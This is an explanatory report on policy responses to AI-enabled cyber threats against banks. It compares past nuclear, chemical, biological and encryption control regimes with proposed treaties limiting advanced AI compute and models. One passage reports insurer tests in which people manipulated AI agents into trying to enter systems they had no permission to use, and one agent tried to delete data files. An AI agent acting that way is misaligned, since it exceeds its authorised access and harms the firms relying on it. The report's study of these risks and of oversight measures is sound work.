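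On 7 July 2026, the ECB asked the heads of the largest euro area banks to provide plans by 31 October for defending against AI-enabled attacks. According to Linklaters, it wanted banks to find and patch flaws first, and to review how their supplier contracts handle software changes. The ECB's *Letter on AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) also told them to replace outdated technology and improve their crisis management. Replacing old core systems can take a large bank years, so most of that work will come too late to defend against the current generation of models.

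### What other authorities asked for in 2026

In May, the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience, with practical steps for financial firms. In July, the *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026) described measures that firms might take under existing EU law.

In his *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, published on 31 August, Andrew Bailey (2026) warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk and so undermine confidence across the whole system. He asked financial firms to make sure that they and their critical suppliers could recover from an attack. He also called on governments to prioritise the safe release and deployment of AI models (FSB, 2026). The request to governments matters more for non-proliferation because they, unlike the FSB, can control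 the release of a model.

The FSB's own work has been more modest. It consulted in June on sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI and published the final version on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the 12 practices. Four cover how a firm is run, including who is responsible for AI. The other eight cover an AI system from the first risk assessment through testing and human oversight to its suppliers. The final version covers AI agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers in more detail than the draft.

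Tests at a large life insurer, described in the report, show why AI agents need close supervision. People could manipulate the agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. An insurer that limited its agents' access and tested them before use, as the FSB recommends, would have a good chance of catching such problems.

The practices are voluntary, and the FSB did not write them for the dangers of frontier models, as Orrick (2026) pointed out when the consultation opened. They also mostly concern the safety of individual firms, so a hundred funds could follow all 12 and still sell the same bonds on the same afternoon, with each fund's agents working as intended. The FSB plans to continue its work on the safe adoption of AI next year, according to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026).

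Some of the proposals by Cecchetti and colleagues deal more directly with how firms' use of AI affects others:

- Labels on financial products would tell customers when a product uses AI. A label would reveal little about simultaneous selling unless supervisors also knew what triggers the AI to sell.
- "Skin in the game" rules would make AI providers and users bear some of the risk they create. They could work well when one faulty agent causes a loss, but it would be hard to divide the bill for a fire sale to which a hundred agents each contributed a little.
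- Changes to the law on insider trading and market abuse could cover conduct that no person planned, perhaps including the trading programs that learned to hold back without communicating.
- Supervisors would get more staff, better computers and stronger powers of enforcement, and would cooperate more across borders.

The last proposal, from Breeden, is for central banks to use AI themselves, for example to simulate the financial system and look for ways it could fail. This is less novel than the other proposals but may be the most useful, because supervisors can't enforce any of these rules on systems they don't understand.

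### AI developers and the EU AI Act

All these tools work through financial firms and their suppliers. If a bank buys an AI model, its supervisor can ask how the bank tested it and tell the bank to stop using it. The supervisor has no such control over a criminal who uses the same model to attack the bank, because the criminal won't follow the supervisor's rules and any contract between the bank and the developer doesn't cover the criminal's use. Putting OpenAI and Anthropic on the DORA list would give the ESAs oversight of the services those companies sell to banks, but no power to block the release of a model that is good at hacking.

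The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap because it applies to the developers themselves. It has special rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The developer must test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, run its own tests on a model, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

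"Systemic risk" has different meanings in the AI Act and in finance. The Act uses it for large-scale harm from the most capable models, including harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would pose a systemic risk under the Act even if no bank were affected. A simple rule that makes hundreds of funds sell when prices swing could be a systemic risk in finance, but the Act's rules on systemic risk would not cover it because it isn't a general-purpose model. A model that can break into many banks at once would pose a systemic risk in both senses.

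The ESRB thinks the Act could address some of its concerns in that overlap. The Commission, unlike any financial supervisor, could require a developer to show that its safeguards stop a model from attacking payment systems. It would need financial supervisors' help to judge the answer, since the Act's enforcers don't oversee payment systems. Cecchetti and colleagues caution that current AI rules, including the Act, focus on protecting individuals and may not go far enough on risks to the financial system.

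The Act also covers foreign developers only once they put a model on the EU market or people in the EU use its output. A developer that keeps a model out of the EU may therefore avoid the Act, although a thief could still use that model against a European bank. Withdrawing a dangerous model from the EU market would not stop attackers elsewhere from using it, and it would leave European banks without a tool for finding their own flaws. To keep such a model from attackers outside the EU, European governments would need the cooperation of the countries where developers build it.

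## How nuclear, chemical and biological weapons regimes work

The nuclear agreements that Lagarde invoked are the best-known attempt to keep a dangerous technology from spreading. States have also made agreements on chemical and biological weapons, and the United States once tried to keep strong encryption software from foreigners. Some of these efforts worked far better than others, and physics and chemistry explain the differences as much as diplomacy does.

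### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 and has about 190 members. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members join as states without nuclear weapons.

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), sets different duties for states with and without nuclear weapons. States with nuclear weapons may not give them to anyone or help a state without them to build one. States without them may not make or acquire any, and must accept safeguards, which are the declarations, accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The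 five nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept these inspections, but all five volunteer some sites, according to NEI Magazine's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

In return, every member has an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members with the technology should share it. This gives countries that want reactors a practical reason to join. All members also promise to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, but this promise has no deadline or inspectors. Argentine critics called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*.

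The record on disarmament gives such critics some support. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, mostly through cuts by Washington and Moscow. But their last treaty limiting long-range weapons expired in February 2026, after President Trump declined a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's limits for another year (Arms Control Association, *Virtual Briefing*). China is expanding its arsenal. In May, the NPT's review conference ended without an agreed text for the third time in a row, partly because of a dispute between the United States and Iran (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026).

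The NPT also bars members from selling nuclear material, or equipment made specially for producing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. In 1974 India, which had not joined, exploded a device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on a list of sensitive goods and on conditions for selling them. The list is not legally binding, so each government applies it through national export controls.

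Such controls work best when only a few companies can make the goods and nobody steals the designs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, copied plans for centrifuges (fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium) while working for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s. He used the plans to help Pakistan build its bomb and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### How much material may go missing, and for how long

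A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium is only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction most easily, and enrichment raises that share. The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for the usual manufacturing losses. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives the time limits for detecting a diversion of material. These limits are longer for states where the agency has concluded that there is no hidden material.

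| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other forms | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other forms | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
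| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Eight kilograms of plutonium metal, one significant quantity, would fit in a half-litre bottle. A significant quantity of ordinary reactor fuel, enriched to 4.5 per cent, contains about 1.7 tonnes of uranium, which would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb. Inspectors can therefore leave most of the civilian industry alone for months at a time and concentrate on a few dangerous materials. Even so, a state with plutonium metal and everything else ready could finish its bomb parts in 10 days, well within the inspectors' one-month detection goal.

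Nuclear inspectors check for missing material by taking the opening stock, adding what came in, subtracting what went out and comparing the result with what is there. This is easy with fuel rods, which they can count, but much harder at a plant that dissolves used fuel and separates the plutonium, because every measurement has some error.

Suppose such a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and the yearly balance has a standard error of 1 per cent, or 80 kg. The IAEA usually accepts a false alarm rate of at most 5 per cent, so here it would raise an alarm only if more than 132 kg seemed to be missing. If someone had taken 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 per cent, barely above the false alarm rate. To detect the theft 90 per cent of the time, the inspectors would need a standard error below 3 kg. They therefore also measure more often, seal containers and install cameras.

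### Members that cheated or left, and states that never joined

In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and under regular inspection. Inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared, but Iraq did its weapons work elsewhere, sometimes in other buildings on the same site. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a weapon design and 36.3 kg of weapons-grade uranium, more than a significant quantity. Iraq may have been less than a year from a test, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

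Until Iraq's secret nuclear weapons work came to light in 1991, the IAEA had mainly checked whether states' declarations were correct. Afterwards it also tried to check whether they were complete. The Additional Protocol of 1997 requires a state to report more of its nuclear activities, including research and centrifuge manufacturing, and gives inspectors access to more places at short notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces for dust, because a few particles of enriched uranium may reveal hidden work. By about 2021 the protocol was in force in 136 states, by the IAEA's count. But it is voluntary, so a state that is hiding nuclear work can decline it. Syria, which had not adopted it, built a reactor that the IAEA largely missed before Israel bombed it in 2007.

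A state can build up nuclear expertise as a member of the NPT and then leave, as North Korea did. In 1992, inspectors' samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, suspended the notice a day before it took effect, and left in January 2003. Members must normally give three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already served nearly all of it ten years earlier. The IAEA's board reported the case to the UN Security Council in February 2003, as *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) recounts. The Council did not punish the withdrawal, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

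Iran may do the same. Inspectors have been unable to check the country's near weapons-grade uranium since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The IAEA's last estimate before the bombing was about 440 kg enriched to 60 per cent, which contains more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect any diversion of such material within one month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to check for 17 months.

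The IAEA's board voted in September to refer Iran to the Security Council, as 刁 and 沙达提 (2026) reported in *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*. Iranian lawmakers have since drafted several bills to leave the NPT and are waiting for the country's leaders to decide, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). Iran complains that two nuclear-armed states attacked sites under safeguards. Whatever Iran's own breaches, other governments may conclude that accepting inspectors does not protect them from attack.

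South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1991, after dismantling its bombs, and admitted in 1993 that they had existed. Inspectors compared the old operating records of its enrichment plant with the uranium still in store and found no sign that any was missing. South Africa disarmed mainly because the Soviet threat was fading, white rule was about to end and Cuban troops were leaving Angola, where South African forces had fought them. The NPT mattered less to that decision, but membership gave the government a way to prove that the bombs were gone.

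India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not confirm having them. The IAEA inspects only particular sites and materials in these countries, under separate agreements. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main trade restriction, which gave India much of the benefit of treaty membership without the obligations.

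### What alliances and the difficulty of making a bomb achieved

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. It is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), because governments choose whether to join. If 90 of 100 countries had no interest in the bomb and joined, while the other ten wanted it and stayed out, membership would predict restraint perfectly even though the treaty had changed no one's behaviour.

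The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by comparing members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. They estimated that a country's chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the NPT and 1.14 per cent inside it, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. If each year were independent, the chance over 20 years would be about 75 per cent outside and 20 per cent inside. The method can't fully account for a government's intention to seek a bomb, which it has strong reason to hide. Of 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the NPT to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear link.

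Alliances explain some of the restraint. West Germany pursued the bomb between 1954 and 1969, even though the United States had promised to defend it. Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that Washington may also have had to threaten to withdraw its protection before West Germany gave up. West Germany then signed the NPT, but American pressure had already produced much of its restraint. The superpowers' control over their allies can't explain every case, since Argentina and Brazil joined the NPT after the Cold War.

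Making the material was also very hard. Producing uranium and plutonium took more than four-fifths of the money for the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that this barrier has since become much lower, because a basic centrifuge uses 1960s technology and a secret centrifuge plant is very hard to detect. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp found 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with modest technical and human resources. Kemp therefore wants policy to focus on why states want the bomb.

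If Kemp is right, many countries that could build a nuclear bomb have chosen not to, so export controls cannot be the main reason they don't have one. The NPT probably helped most by making secret programmes easier to discover, which gave powerful states time to respond with sanctions, threats or offers. Its effect depended on those states being willing to act.

### Inspecting the chemical industry

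The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, gives no state special rights. Every member must destroy its chemical weapons and make no more. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a draft AI treaty from If Anyone Builds It, cites the convention as a precedent and gives its membership as 193.

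Preventing new production is harder, because many of the ingredients have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but is also one chemical step away from mustard gas. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, according to their danger and their use in industry. Nerve agents such as sarin are on the strictest list, and a country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on that list, for purposes such as research and medicine. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that is now a raw material for plastics, is on the loosest list. Countries have to declare a factory that makes it only if output exceeds 30 tonnes a year.

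Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of the declared factories. They check that the equipment and records match the declared products and that nobody is making chemicals from the strictest list, but they don't try to account for every kilogram.

American chemical companies helped design these inspections and took part in trials, partly to make sure the rules protected their trade secrets. They also had a commercial reason to support the convention. Members may not sell chemicals on the two stricter lists to countries outside it, so companies in a country that stayed out would have lost customers.

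The convention also lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member can't refuse. No member has ever used this power, perhaps because governments fear a demand in return or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

Some members have cheated. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed all its chemical weapons. In 2018, attackers whom Britain identified as Russian military intelligence officers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Members did not add Novichok agents to the lists until 2019. The convention bans any poison intended as a weapon, listed or not, but routine inspections are based on the lists.

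### Why the talks on biological inspections failed in 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has no inspectors. Members are supposed to exchange yearly reports about their laboratories, but nobody checks them. The Soviet Union joined at the start and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

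Nuclear-style accounting would not work for biological weapons, because germs multiply. If bacteria double every hour, one gram can become a tonne in 20 hours, given enough nutrients and large enough tanks, so an inspector who accounted for all but one gram still could not rule out a large stockpile. Inspecting the tanks would not help much either, because vaccine factories use similar ones and can clean them before a visit.

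Negotiators spent more than six years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. Under their draft, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, received occasional visits and accepted investigations when another state suspected a violation. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the visits would fail to catch a careful cheat, expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories, and weaken existing export controls. The talks ended because any agreement required consensus.

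The first two American objections were difficult to satisfy together, because inspectors would need more access to catch careful cheating, but more access would expose more secrets. This conflict had been milder in the chemical negotiations, since chemical inspectors could look for particular molecules and ignore most of a factory's other activity. Supporters of the biological draft replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive. They may have been right, but a state that cheated and still passed could have cited the result as proof of its innocence.

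### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The United States made a much more ambitious proposal when it was the only country with the bomb. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, starting with the uranium mines.

The idea that only an international authority should run enrichment plants came from a committee of American officials and scientists who thought inspections alone would fail. If a country could legally run its own enrichment plant, inspectors would have to work out what it intended to do with the uranium, and it could switch to making bombs at short notice. If national plants were banned, the discovery of one would prove a violation. The NPT instead lets members enrich uranium under inspection, which is why governments have argued for two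 decades about what Iran's plants are for.

The Baruch Plan failed because neither side would make the first concession. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, and Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb and the destruction of American stocks before it accepted such controls. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A different order of steps might not have saved the plan, since Stalin already had a bomb programme and little reason to trust an authority in which the United States would have had more allies.

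### American export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a weapon, and companies needed a licence to export it, which they could usually get only if the keys were short, typically 40 binary digits (bits). A computer that tried 10 million keys a second would get through all 1.1 trillion or so 40-bit keys in about 31 hours, but would need about a trillion trillion years to get through all the 128-bit keys.

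The controls were hard to enforce because copying software costs almost nothing. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP for free in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years without bringing charges. PGP's supporters later printed its source code as books, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

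The controls also made users of American software easier to attack. In 1997 the government began to allow stronger encryption for banking, since banks needed it to protect payments. By then foreign companies were selling strong encryption, and American companies complained that they were losing sales. The government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000.

The controls slowed the spread of strong encryption in everyday products, which probably helped American intelligence agencies. But the weak versions remained in use long afterwards. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using export-era keys, which by then were easy to break.

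### Conditions for success

Four conditions help to explain why some of these efforts went better than others.

| | Scarce input that inspectors can detect | Few suppliers | Civilian use separable from harmful use | Bargain worth joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly | Partly, by level of enrichment | For most states |
| Chemical weapons | No | No | Partly, by molecule and quantity | Yes |
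| Biological weapons | No | No | Hardly | Weak |
| Encryption | No | Not for long | No | None |

A regime can succeed without a scarce ingredient or a small number of suppliers. The Chemical Weapons Convention has neither, but it imposes the same duties on every member, and membership protects trade. The Baruch Plan failed even though uranium was scarce and only one country could build a bomb, because the Soviet Union did not think the bargain was worth accepting.

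Four technologies are too few to show which condition matters most, and how useful a weapon is also makes a difference. Armies can often protect themselves from chemical weapons with masks and suits, so most governments lost little by giving them up. Governments find it much harder to give up something they believe their security or prosperity depends on.

AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Advanced AI chips are a little like enriched uranium, since few companies can make them and a large data centre is hard to hide. A trained model is more like encryption software, because anyone who has a copy can make another. Civilian use is also hard to separate from harmful use, since the ability to find a flaw in a bank's software is equally useful to the bank and to a thief. Countries without frontier developers would need a reason to join, perhaps guaranteed access to the models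 that others build. Draft treaties such as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) already borrow from the nuclear and chemical agreements, but trained models lack the physical properties that made uranium easier to control.

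## Proposed treaties to limit advanced AI

Lagarde named the Cold War agreements as her model but did not propose what states should limit, who could keep the most capable models or who would inspect them. Researchers and campaigners have drafted treaty designs, though mostly not to protect the financial system but to stop AI from causing human extinction or helping terrorists kill large numbers of people.

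A treaty on AI models that can hack could limit chips, training runs, research that makes training cheaper, copying of the finished models, or how people use them. Chips are the easiest to count, but limiting them also holds back harmless work. A ban on using AI to attack payment systems would restrict almost nothing useful, but inspectors can't watch everyone who has a computer. Most detailed proposals therefore concentrate on hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of them in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that seven included on-site inspectors, but only two limited chip production.

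The proposals also differ on who may keep the technology. Miotti proposed in 2023 to cap the compute of any model, whoever owned it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would stop new frontier models but leave existing ones in use. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, would let the major powers keep frontier AI and deny it to terrorists and small hostile states.

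| Proposal | What it would limit | Who may keep the most capable models | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap, 2023 | Training, possession and use of models above the cap | Nobody | Each government at first, an international agency later |
| MIRI agreement, 2025 | Chip clusters, new training runs and AI research | Whoever already has them | The United States and China, with a joint technical body |
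| Non-proliferation to rogue actors, 2025 | Chip sales, theft of models and misuse by customers | Major powers and their companies | Export control authorities and AI companies |

### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt might last for decades, until researchers know how to build such a system safely. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Their draft limits compute instead:

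- Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP would be illegal.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Smaller training runs would need no permission.
- Further training of a model that already exists could use at most 10^23 FLOP.

The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, was trained with about four times the ban's limit. People could keep using existing models above the limit, partly because many are open-weight.

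Members would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be registered and in a monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP of training and two years to perform 10^24, so the owner of an unregistered cluster could train a small model but would struggle to train a banned one. Members would also track new chips from factory to data centre, and the agreement's governing council could cap yearly production.

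Compute limits become weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. The agreement would therefore restrict research into more efficient training, better AI chips and ways to spread training across many small sites. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

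Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and each would have a veto. The companion draft from If Anyone Builds It has a 15-member council that decides most questions by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have permanent seats, and the other ten members are elected. The membership rules matter to the euro area because France would have a permanent seat under the companion draft, but no European country would have a seat at the start under the MIRI agreement.

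Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, but they describe one possible route to it in six stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as financial systems. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and warn each other of large training runs. Next, they would negotiate the limits, test the inspections and put the agreement into force. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence under supervision.

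The draft's introduction lists several drawbacks of the agreement. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, governments could abuse their new powers, and the agreement would "impose costs on industry and financial markets". Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent.

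### The compute cap of 2023

Miotti's earlier treaty set its ban at the same level, 10^24 FLOP, but would have prohibited possessing or using a model above the cap as well as training one. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 such models as of mid-2025, and a bank that relied on any of them would have had to stop using it. Verification was much weaker, because states would have reported their own large concentrations of chips and the treaty left the creation of an inspection agency to later negotiations.

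The draft is now mainly of historical interest, but Miotti, who wrote it, is still campaigning. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

### Keeping AI from terrorists and small hostile states

Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. With Wang, they argue that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, such as hacking. They expect the major powers to restrain one another mainly by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, and they propose a non-proliferation policy to restrain everyone else.

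Under a non-proliferation policy, governments would license sales of advanced chips, record every resale and send inspectors to confirm that the chips were where their owners said. Chips could also report their location and shut down in a country where they weren't allowed. AI companies would guard their models against theft and screen customers' requests, much as DNA synthesis companies check orders for dangerous pathogens.

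Hendrycks and colleagues base the case for secrecy on "patch lag". Software that gets frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, can keep up with attackers. Critical infrastructure often can't, because it has to run without interruption or because the company that wrote the software has closed. An attacker with a good model could then use the same flaw for years. Banks run modern browsers on staff computers, but their underlying systems sometimes run decades-old programs, so the argument only partly applies to them.

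### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023, the leaders of OpenAI suggested that superintelligence would eventually require a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. UN Secretary-General António Guterres expressed support for such a body soon afterwards (Miotti, 2023).

Under the nuclear model, an international agency like the IAEA would inspect for compliance with an AI treaty, but the model doesn't establish what inspectors would measure. The IAEA can measure plutonium in kilograms, while an AI agency would have to count chips, training runs or something else, and states would first have to agree on the limit. The IAEA also already existed when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, having opened more than a decade earlier, in 1957, whereas states would have to create an AI inspectorate from nothing.

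The researcher Haydn Belfield has proposed a fuller version, with an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this and similar plans as still conceptual or in early negotiation. The plans depend on tools that are not yet developed to the necessary standard, such as tamper-proof meters inside chips.

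Governments have so far agreed on much less. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments, but neither has the power to inspect data centres. In 2024 the United States and China reached an understanding that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. This understanding is a useful precedent for an agreement between the two countries, but it limits only one use of AI and does not restrict any model.

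Public support for global rules grew in September 2026, when leaders at the UN called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but asked for practical solutions. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, cited nuclear weapons as proof that the world can govern such dangers. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. Governments would still have to agree on an inspectorate for AI and what it may inspect.

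### A plan that would spread frontier AI

*Plan A*, by the American research group AI Futures Project, proposes a form of arms control that would slow the most advanced AI but, unlike non-proliferation, let more companies have it. It describes a world that delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a timetable in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. The difficulty is that the world keeps adding compute during the pause, so each year a secret project could surpass the most advanced permitted AI in less time. If such a project needed 12 months in 2035 and the compute available to it doubled every year, a project that started in 2037 would need only three.

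### Effects on attacks against banks

The MIRI agreement would come too late to keep models that can hack from criminals. It would leave in circulation the models that the attackers in South Korea used, and its chip limits would not stop people from running them. An unregistered cluster could have up to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, and a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A criminal group could therefore own an unregistered cluster large enough for such a model.

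A freeze could still give banks time to repair their software. Suppose today's models can find 1,000 serious flaws in programs that many banks share, and software makers fix 30 per cent of the outstanding flaws each year. If better models reveal another 300 flaws a year, the total stays at 1,000. Without better models, it falls to 168 after five years. The real improvement would be smaller, because programmers would keep making mistakes. Scher and colleagues also warn that new ways of prompting could make an old model perform much better.

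The policy of Hendrycks and colleagues fits this danger better, because it targets attackers and leaves banks free to use the best models for defence. But it has to succeed every time, because screening customers no longer helps once a capable open-weight model is out. Britain's cyber agency has found that attackers already rely on cheap open models. The policy also lets the major powers keep their hacking models, so it would not prevent the ESRB's middle scenario, in which powerful states use such models to spy on European banks.

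The promise of no first use may be the most useful idea for banks in any of these proposals. It would forbid the kind of attack in the ESRB's most severe scenario, in which a hostile state targets payment and settlement systems. The United States and China could make the promise without registering any chips. It would not bind criminals or other governments, and a victim might be unable to prove who had attacked. But the two countries have the best models, and they would give up almost nothing by making it.

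### Effects on trading agents and AI providers

None of these designs would do much to stop AI agents from all selling at once, because the shared triggers in Kohli's simulation are simple rules that can run on an old laptop. At most, a freeze might keep the similar errors that Ross and colleagues found from becoming more alike.

Some of the proposed controls could make AI provider failures worse. A bank might have 24 H100 chips of its own to keep checking payments for fraud if its usual provider fails. The MIRI agreement would require those chips to be in a monitored facility, and the bank might have to move them into a large data centre and use them remotely. Its backup could then fail at the same time as everyone else's. If inspectors could not determine what the chips in a facility were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, even if banks relied on them.

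Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that need regular authorisation to keep working. That would make smuggled chips less useful, but a fault at the body that issues the authorisations could stop legitimate chips everywhere. Banks could keep using their chips through a week's outage if each authorisation lasted 90 days, but not if it lasted an hour. Longer authorisations would be safer for banks but would also let smuggled chips work for longer.

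*Plan A* would reduce systemic financial risk more than the stricter proposals, because a bank could switch AI providers more easily if dozens of companies offered frontier models and did not all rent computers from the same few cloud companies.

### Effects on the investment boom

The MIRI agreement would do the most damage to investors. Suppose a data centre earns $2 billion a year, half from companies that train large models and half from customers who use existing ones. A ban on large training runs would cut its revenue to $1 billion, less than the $1.2 billion it owes its lenders each year, and it would default. Even if the agreement took effect in stages, share prices would fall as soon as investors expected the later stages to happen.

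The limit on chip research would reduce the financial damage. If members stopped developing better chips, the existing chips that secure many loans would keep their value for longer, provided enough customers still wanted to run the models already on the market.

*Plan A* would be gentler because companies could go on developing AI until 2035 and would know the date years ahead. However, the data centres built in the meantime would add to the compute available for a secret project. The MIRI agreement addresses this by allowing a cap on chip production, at the expense of chipmakers and their shareholders. Terms that benefit chip investors therefore tend to make a pause less secure, so a finance minister and a defence minister might want quite different treaties.

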